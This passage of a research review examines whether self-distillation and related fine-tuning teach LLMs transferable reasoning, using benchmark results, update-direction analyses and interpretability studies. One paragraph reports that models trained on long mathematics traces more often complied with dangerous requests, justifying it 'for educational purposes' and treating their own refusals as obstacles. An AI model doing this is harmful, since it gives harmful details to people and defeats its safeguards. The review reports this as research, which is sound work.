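Training on tool use with SDPO slightly raised the student's average in the other domains, while GRPO lowered it. With SDPO, the student improved in biology and chemistry and declined in physics and materials science. This apparent exception is hard to describe as a skill spreading from tool use, because SDPO made the student worse at tool use itself.

These domains are also a weak test of reasoning, because a student can answer by picking one of four options or by filling in a software call whose form the prompt largely determines. Problems where checking is more likely to change the answer would better test whether a student had learned to check its work.

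*DemoPSD* reports that a modified method avoids much of the harm. The method adjusts training according to how much the teacher and student disagree, so that the student doesn't collapse onto the teacher. After training on the same science questions, its students scored an average of 7.91 points higher than SDPO's on a separate set of graduate-level questions. At least part of SDPO's problem therefore lies in its loss, and other forms of self-distillation may not have the same problem.

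### Would a small step help on new problems?

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* compares update directions for SDPO as well as for OPSD. If J is the model's expected reward on problems outside the training set, then moving the weights θ a small distance η in direction g changes the reward by approximately

$$J(\theta+\eta g)-J(\theta)\approx \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)\cdot g$$

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which reward on those problems rises fastest. A small step along g raises that reward if g points partly the same way as ∇J and lowers it if g points partly the opposite way. The researchers estimated ∇J by running GRPO on the test problems and discarding the update. They then measured the cosine similarity between ∇J and each method's first update, on the same scale from −1 to 1. Two random directions in a model with billions of weights would have a cosine very close to 0,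 so even 0.1 is meaningful if the estimate is accurate.

For programming, GRPO's updates had cosines of 0.121, 0.070 and 0.422 on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and OLMo, and SDPO's had cosines of −0.167, 0.013 and 0.062. For mathematics, all 24 variants of OPSD on the four Qwen3 models had negative cosines, between −0.205 and −0.067. The mathematics cosines for GRPO and OPSD on OLMo were all too close to zero to interpret.

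Self-distillation gave the steady signal that its inventors promised. Its updates were nearly identical from run to run, whereas GRPO's varied a great deal. But the direction of self-distillation's updates usually did not raise reward on new problems. This is evidence against the assumption that a copy of the model with a solution in its prompt approximates the ideal teacher.

The test is much less reliable for predicting the effect of a whole training run. SDPO's cosine on OLMo was slightly positive, yet that model lost 9.9 points on new problems. The measurement applies only to a very small change from the starting weights, and a student's weights can move far from there in 200 training steps.

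### Learning new skills without losing old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues report much more favourable results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. For each training question, the teacher's prompt included an expert demonstration. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, it improved at each and kept the earlier ones. A model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations lost each skill when it began training on the next.

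They also tested the model's existing abilities on six general benchmarks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and simple programming. Self-distillation on a single skill barely changed the scores, while fine-tuning lowered them considerably. Self-distillation also raised the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for every k up to 128, so the student was evidently not just giving its most likely answers more often.

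In their experiment with articles on recent natural disasters, Shenfeld and colleagues also asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. The self-distilled model answered 98 per cent correctly and the fine-tuned model 80 per cent. The self-distilled model generalised, since it had to use the facts in a new way, but it carried over knowledge rather than a way of solving problems.

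Self-distillation could also preserve a model's existing long reasoning. When OLMo-3-7B-Think was trained this way on demonstrations that contained no reasoning, its accuracy on medical questions rose from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent, and its responses became about 9 per cent shorter. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations lowered accuracy to 23.5 per cent. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to get a model to write out its reasoning if it didn't already do so. If that limit applies generally, self-distillation may be better at preserving existing ways of working than at teaching new ones.

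Hübotter and colleagues ran a similar check on SDPO. Training on LiveCodeBench lowered the average score on general tests of instruction following, writing and knowledge from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The difference between the methods is small, and neither showed the heavy losses seen in the science experiments.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with fine-tuning on demonstrations, and self-distillation may well forget less than that method but more than GRPO. They also tested mainly whether the student kept its old abilities, which it could do without gaining anything in a new domain, so their results are stronger evidence against forgetting than for transfer.

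The results also depend on the choice of test. In *Denser ≠ Better*, SDPO did the most harm on tasks that were partly similar to the training tasks. Neighbouring sciences probably belong to that group, whereas tests of common sense or writing are less similar. That would explain why general benchmarks showed little harm, but not why tool use suffered after training on chemistry or physics.

In the science experiments, SDPO's accuracy in materials science, physics and tool use often peaked early and then fell steadily as the student kept training on a different domain.

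How the teacher is updated also affects the result. In *Denser ≠ Better*, a student trained on mathematics scored 56.4 per cent on AIME with a frozen teacher, but only 34.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the student's weights were mixed into the teacher at each step. Updating the teacher every ten steps instead, in larger jumps at a matched overall rate, restored the score to 55.0 per cent. A teacher that changes at every step can absorb the student's quirks and immediately train the student on them.

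Even a frozen teacher did not solve the problem of learning several subjects in a row. After the student trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in that order, its mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4 per cent, close to where it began, and its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9. GRPO's student ended above the starting model in every category. Shenfeld and colleagues' teachers had expert demonstrations, while SDPO's relied on the student's own successful attempts. This may be why Shenfeld's sequence succeeded and SDPO's did not, but the tasks and models also differed.

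In the same paper, SDPO training on science questions, with a frozen teacher, raised AIME accuracy from 32.7 to 55.6 per cent, almost as much as training on mathematics did. GRPO on the same questions raised it only to 35.0 per cent. SDPO training on programming and on tool use also raised AIME accuracy, to 49.6 and 47.7 per cent. Because such different subjects all produced large gains, the cause is probably something the training runs have in common, such as responses that finish before the token limit. A general reasoning skill is a possible but less likely cause, because accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell after SDPO training on every subject, including science.

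### Does imitation generalise worse than reinforcement learning?

More broadly, researchers debate whether models that imitate solutions generalise as well as models that practise and receive rewards. This matters for self-distillation because the student learns from the teacher's predictions, as in imitation, and from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. In the first, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new rule. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 3.4 per cent. The second was a navigation task that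 used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Accuracy per step in the test rose from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent with RL and fell to 1.3 per cent with SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced this kind of failure to training prompts that never changed. They trained a model on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested it with prompts that announced new commands, such as numbers. In one test, they announced the new commands but scored the model as if the old ones still applied. Its success rate was close to its rate on the training task, so it could still solve the puzzles but was not following the new instructions. When they gave the commands random names in each training example, the model learned to use the commands given in the prompt, and it did much better with unfamiliar ones. Harder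 puzzles required another change, adding written reasoning to the training examples.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, either by fine-tuning it on a larger model's reasoning traces or with GRPO. On four tests of science, programming, planning and medical knowledge, the average score rose from 30.2 per cent to 45.3 with fine-tuning and 51.0 with GRPO. (The paper prints 60.0 for GRPO, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, fine-tuning lowered the average from 45.7 per cent to 21.1, while GRPO raised it to 53.2.

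Fine-tuning's apparent gain on the reasoning tests comes almost entirely from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6 per cent. Without the planning test, the average rose by less than a point, compared with nearly 10 for GRPO. The untrained model may have scored badly on planning because it didn't answer in the expected format.

Two later studies weaken the case against imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the fine-tuning for one pass through the data and also found little transfer. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other domains often dipped, recovered and then rose above the starting model's. By the end of training on mathematics alone, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent in programming and from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on GPQA. With SDPO, by contrast, scores peaked early and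 later declined over 200 steps, so longer training may not help in self-distillation.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually trains on far more text than fine-tuning. Their GRPO run used eight attempts per problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they gave fine-tuning as many attempts as GRPO, about 138,000 in total, including wrong ones, it matched GRPO on general reasoning. Fine-tuning on a mixture of sources beat GRPO. The larger training sets contained more examples of rarely used solution methods, and the trained models used those methods more often on tests outside mathematics.

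In the best mixture, though, 90 per cent of the examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues' reasoning examples also came from such a model. Imitation can evidently pass on what a model has discovered through reinforcement learning, but these experiments don't show that imitation can make the same discoveries without it.

Problems with answer format also make some comparisons less meaningful. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, one fine-tuned model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could read.

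Reinforcement learning doesn't transfer everywhere either. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on one subject at a time. Training on logic raised the logic score from 21 to 98 per cent, but training on science raised it only from 22 to 26. The logic-trained model's GPQA score rose from 8 to 22 per cent, which is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the model may mainly have learned to format its answers correctly.

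### Techniques across domains

SDPO distilled successful attempts and feedback, and Shenfeld and colleagues distilled demonstrations. In both cases, the teacher's prompt contained problem-specific help. SDPO's failures are therefore evidence about distilling that help, not about distilling a general instruction to decompose problems or check work. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* also excludes workflow methods such as OPHSD from its conclusions.

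Ren and colleagues ran the closest test of whether a technique transfers across domains. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 Countdown puzzles with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The solutions contain a lot of trial and error, checking and backtracking, but no knowledge beyond arithmetic. For comparison, they trained other copies on mathematics solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed.

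| Model and training | AIME 2024 | Programming | GPQA | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, tidy mathematics | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 12.0 | 29.1 | 39.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 26.0 | 32.8 | 41.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tidy mathematics | 13.3 | 31.8 | 45.1 | 63.7 |
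| InternLM2.5-20B, before | 1.7 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 51.1 |
| InternLM2.5-20B, Countdown | 2.3 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 39.6 |
| InternLM2.5-20B, tidy mathematics | 5.0 | 17.9 | 35.7 | 52.6 |

The AIME gains in the two Qwen models are impressive because training on Countdown includes no competition mathematics. Ren and colleagues conclude that procedures such as backtracking can transfer if the model already has the necessary knowledge. All three models also improved at programming. The science results are less clear, because training on tidy mathematics solutions helped two of the three models more than training on Countdown did.

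The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of reasoning at length. Qwen3-14B may have learned to write long traces in Countdown and then used what it already knew about mathematics, much as students of thinking-mode teachers do. A control group trained on equally long Countdown traces without useful checks would help distinguish these explanations. The examples also came from a larger model, so this was not self-distillation.

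Other fine-tuning experiments are consistent with the idea that what carries over is a habit or style. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models trained on science traces improved by similar amounts, including on mathematics, whether the traces were right or wrong. A student that gains about as much from wrong traces as from right ones has probably not learned to tell good steps from bad ones.

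*D-COT* (2026) teaches an explicit reasoning structure by using tags in the training text to mark separate phases for gathering constraints, exploring solutions and doing focused computation. The training problems concern cybersecurity incidents and supply chains, while the tests are GPQA and MMLU-Pro, whose questions have little in common with the training problems. The paper argues that any improvement must come from the structure of the reasoning, because the training taught none of the relevant science. The choice of subjects largely rules out leaked knowledge, but shorter responses or a clearer answer format could also explain an improvement, so the right comparison is a student trained on the same problems without the tagged phases.

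*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a separate teacher improved students' mathematics even when every training prompt concerned programming or science. Training on prompts about following instructions could also transfer some of the teacher's other abilities. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the prompts. A gain in a new domain may therefore reflect the teacher's general ability, and a comparison with an unsteered teacher would show whether it does.

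Neither SDPO nor these fine-tuning experiments tested, in another domain, a model that had learned from a copy of itself steered to use a reasoning technique. Wu and colleagues did test distilled problem decomposition across domains, but their teacher was GPT-3.5, and they found a clear gain in only one direction. SkillFactory trained models on their own attempts, but it used the answer key to select the examples and did much of the training with GRPO.

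Ren and colleagues also found that a habit can transfer to other domains and do harm there. After training on long mathematics traces, models became more likely to comply with dangerous requests. They often began with a warning, justified complying with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. Such rationalising appeared in 67.3 per cent of responses, compared with 31.0 per cent after training on the tidy solutions and 6.3 per cent before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist until they found a way past an obstacle, and treated their own reasons for refusing as obstacles too.

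## Evidence from inside the model

A rise in test scores doesn't show whether training gave a model a new ability or made it use an existing one more often. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by comparing models' hidden states before and after training. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning or distillation from a separate teacher, so it provides only indirect evidence about self-distillation.

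### A direction for backtracking

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built vectors for several reasoning behaviours in three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned to reason by imitating a much larger model. The models attempted 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. GPT-4o labelled the passages where the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. The vector for each behaviour was the average hidden state around the passages showing that behaviour, minus the overall average.

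On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. Each vector averages over all ten categories, so backtracking seems to have something in common across subjects. A stricter test would leave one category out when building the vector and then steer the model on that category. The experiment measured how often each behaviour appeared, but not whether it improved the answers.

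In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the backtracking direction existed before the reasoning training. They ran traces written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through both that model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded hidden states at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, which is usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They chose this position to capture whatever leads to the backtrack rather than the word "wait" itself.

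The vectors from the base model and the reasoning model were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, so the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking vector with five other changes to the hidden states: the average hidden state, random noise, an amplified copy of the current state, and vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, although noise also produced some extra "waits". The vector did not work simply by directly raising the probability of "wait" or "but".

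Nobody knows what the direction represents, so it is unclear whether, in Nelson and Narens's terms, the base model already monitors and the training adds control. The direction is present in much of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and is sometimes absent where it does. The base model was also processing text written by the reasoning model, so the direction may only represent the kind of sentence that tends to come before a "wait". The main measure of backtracking counted "wait" and "hmm", but under strong steering GPT-4o classified fewer than half of the sentences flagged by these keywords as backtracking. Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models and offer the result as proof that such representations can exist, not as a full explanation.

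### Knowing how and learning when

If a base model already has the parts of good reasoning, training might mainly teach it when to use them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by building a hybrid of a base model and a model trained to reason. The base model writes the text while the trained model runs alongside it. When they would choose different next tokens, a classifier reads the trained model's hidden state and picks one of 5 to 15 types of reasoning step. The hybrid then adds a vector for that type to the base model's hidden state, without changing the base model's weights.

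The table gives, for six of the nine pairs, the share of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid recovered. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned through reinforcement learning alone, and QwQ-32B through fine-tuning on reasoning examples followed by reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Grade-school mathematics | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
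| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 14% | 16% |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 11 per cent for the distilled ones. (The listed figures for the four distilled models average 8.5 per cent, or 11 with QwQ-32B included.) In an earlier version, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported recovery of up to 91 per cent and drew a conclusion about reasoning models in general. In the revised version, they limit the claim in the title mainly to reinforcement learning, and argue that distillation on another model's text also teaches new ways of reasoning.

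The hybrid's gains depended on both when it was steered and which type of step it was steered towards. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full hybrid recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on the first two tests. Picking the type of step at random reduced this to 20 to 28 per cent. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28 per cent for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse than its base model. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) similarly attributes most of the gap between a base model and a reasoning model to about 8 per cent of the words, mostly at early points where the model chooses how to approach the problem.

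But "when" covers more than metacognition here. The step types lean towards mathematics and often include numerical calculation, so the trained model is partly deciding when to calculate. The hybrid also needs the trained model at every step, so the base model has not learned the timing. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, 40 to 50 per cent of the gap on the harder problems remained. The low recovery for distilled models could reflect poor vectors rather than new abilities, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

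Steering recovered almost none of the gap for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which fits what Ward and colleagues found in the same pair of models. The base model had a direction related to backtracking, but steering could not make it backtrack. A model can therefore represent something useful for a skill without having the skill.

If the distilled models changed more than those trained by reinforcement learning because their teacher reasoned in unfamiliar ways, then self-distillation should have effects more like those of reinforcement learning, since the teacher is a copy of the student.

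### Training only the added vectors

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which the model adds to its hidden state at every token. They compared this with reinforcement learning on all the weights. The table gives accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same collection.

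| Model and problems | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, grade-school | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, grade-school | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, grade-school | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
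| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors matched or nearly matched full training in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and beat it in Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH. They fell 5 to 7 points short of full training in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B on both sets of problems. Small trainable adjustments to the weight matrices closed much of that gap, so some of the gains from full training seem to require more than adding a fixed vector.

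Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features. The assumption is plausible because the vectors contain so few numbers, but the experiment doesn't test it. The gains also include improvements in answer formatting. The grader accepted only answers in a marked box, so a base model scoring around 1 per cent was probably failing to use the box. The instruction-tuned model gives a fairer comparison because it started at 66 per cent.

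In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which closed about half of the gap to full training. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the untrained model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Starting with "To" may lead the model into a worked solution, but it can't depend on the model monitoring its own work. Vectors at earlier layers performed better and had more complicated effects.

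### What distillation changes inside the student

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of on-policy distillation. It uses a crosscoder, a small network that represents several models' hidden states with one shared list of features. A feature is a recurring pattern of activation, such as one that appears at the word "Wait". Because the list is shared, the study can compare how often the same feature is active in each model.

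Three separate teachers were distilled into copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Training gave the student no new features and none of the features that belonged mainly to the teacher. More than 98 per cent of its frequently used features changed in frequency by less than 20 per cent. In the setting where the student changed most, the largest changes occurred mostly at words where the next step of a reasoning trace is determined. The "Wait" feature became 35 per cent less frequent, which brought it close to the teacher's level, while a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" became 42 per cent more frequent.

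These figures are consistent with elicitation, but a change in how often the student uses "Wait" isn't evidence that it uses it at better times. The student could use the word less often without getting better at choosing which steps to question. It had also learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 before the experiment began, so it may have had few reasoning features left to acquire.

Yu and colleagues also studied Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation. The fine-tuning added no features here either, but it changed how strongly the student used existing ones. They then applied those changes to a student that had skipped the fine-tuning, without altering its weights. Its average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent, but fell to 15.9 per cent when they applied the same changes to the wrong features. The gain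 has a wide margin of error (0.5 to 6.0 points), but the fall in the second case makes it unlikely that the gain came from disturbing the model's features in general.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) found some evidence of new features in distilled models. The base and distilled models shared most features, but the distilled models had some of their own for self-reflection and for verifying calculations. Removing reasoning features made words such as "Wait" much less likely in the distilled model and had little effect on the base model. Part of that difference comes from the choice of features, because the researchers removed ones with more weight in the distilled model. Yu and colleagues also warn that the older type of crosscoder can make shared features appear to belong to only one model.

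*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation left 51.6 per cent of Qwen3-8B's weights unchanged at the precision used to store them, compared with 8.1 per cent for supervised fine-tuning and 77.2 per cent for reinforcement learning. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) describes on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning as relying on the same parts of the model.

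*Internalize the Temperature* (2026) studies self-distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student run at a higher sampling temperature. The hidden states of a small Qwen3 student barely changed, with similarities above 0.999, and the small change was near the output. This is unsurprising because temperature alters only the final probabilities. A teacher steered at a middle layer, as in ACSD and ST-OPSD, might change more of the student.

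### Decoding a state and using it

A metacognitive skill probably transfers between subjects only if the model's internal signals about its own work are similar in those subjects. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked in five models for internal signals of six things: whether the model is being evaluated, how capable it is, how risky the task is, how much effort to spend, how expert the audience is, and whether to be precise or exploratory.

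They produced each state with a sentence in the prompt. For capability, the sentence described the model as either an experienced mathematician or a small model that often makes mistakes. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden state as input, to tell the two versions apart. The training questions covered grade-school mathematics for four of the states and general academic knowledge for the other two. On short factual questions from a different benchmark, the probes' average accuracy was at least 75 per cent for four of the six states, against 50 per cent for guessing. The Qwen3 models averaged 81 per cent and Llama-4-Scout only 54.

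This is weaker evidence of generality than it seems, because the factual questions came with the same framing sentences. A probe could succeed by detecting the sentence "Your answer will be scored" rather than any judgement the model had made about its situation. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one probe was perfectly accurate after the first layer, which suggests that it was detecting the wording. A better test would use new wordings, or problems that are hard for the model but don't come with a sentence saying so.

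Even a probe that detected a real state wouldn't show that the model uses it, because a hidden state can contain information that later layers don't use. For example, the researchers could decode the audience's expertise almost perfectly in the larger Qwen3 models, but pushing the hidden state along the corresponding direction by itself barely changed the responses.

Steering along other directions did affect behaviour. Steering a 30-billion-parameter model towards less effort shortened its responses by 28 per cent and raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 81 to 88 per cent. Steering a 14-billion-parameter model towards greater confidence in its ability raised accuracy from 25 to 44 per cent. But 25 per cent is implausibly low for that model on such easy problems, so cut-off or misread answers may explain some of that gain.

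Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) come closer to linking monitoring with control in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They had three 32-billion-parameter models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they proposed an answer in their reasoning traces. For each model, they built a vector from the difference between high and low ratings on each of five collections of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Within each model, the five vectors were very similar, with cosines of at least 0.85.

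Subtracting the confidence vector raised the probability of a next word such as "Wait" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. A vector built from the decision to stop or continue also affected that decision, but it barely changed the confidence ratings. The confidence vector therefore seems to capture something that influences whether the model reconsiders, not just a tendency to write "Wait". In each model, the vector that worked best came from mathematics problems and also affected behaviour in the other subjects.

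Confidence helps a model only if it is lower when the model is wrong. In the two models trained by reinforcement learning, stronger activation along the confidence direction was associated with stopping, even in traces that ended in a wrong answer. In the distilled model, it was unrelated to stopping. Raising confidence from the start of the trace lowered one model's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent, presumably by suppressing some useful checks. Cheng and colleagues caution that a model that responds to an added vector may rely on that direction less in normal use.

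### Directions that carry over poorly

A direction that controls one model may have little effect on a closely related one. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied questions that tempt people into errors such as ignoring base rates. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for these biases moved its rate of tempting wrong answers between 31 and 69 per cent. The same kind of steering changed the rate in R1-Distill-Llama-8B by no more than 5 points, with no steady trend, although a probe could still decode the distinction.

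Ward and colleagues successfully steered the same distilled model with a vector from its base model. The results may differ because their vector concerned backtracking, which the model does often, while the bias direction came from the hidden state before the response began. Over a long trace, the model has many chances to move away from its initial leaning. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that one fixed form of steering failed, and steering with a better-tuned strength or at several layers at once might work.

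The follow-up by Sinii and colleagues shows that vectors trained for mathematics also transfer unevenly. Vectors from a base model gave its instruction-tuned version 55 to 94 per cent of the gain that version got from its own vectors. When vectors from the instruction-tuned version were applied to the base model, the figure was 28 to 38 per cent. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. If small differences in training can make a vector less effective or even harmful, a vector built before self-distillation might gradually lose its effect on a teacher whose weights follow the student's.

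### When better timing would be a skill

Learning when to use an existing ability can be a metacognitive gain, even if self-distillation only elicits what the model can already do. But for the skill to transfer, the model would also have to recognise when to use that ability in new kinds of task. The hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues, the trained vectors and the distilled students of Yu and colleagues were all tested on mathematics, so we can't tell whether they gained a general sense of when to check or a set of mathematical cues. The confidence direction worked in several subjects, but Cheng and colleagues measured it in finished models, not before and after distillation.

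Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a student on mathematics with a teacher steered towards checking. They could then measure the student's confidence direction at right and wrong steps in chemistry and compare the results with the starting model's. If the student had learned when to check across subjects, its confidence would more reliably predict which steps it rechecked than the starting model's did, and a larger share of the rechecked steps would be wrong.
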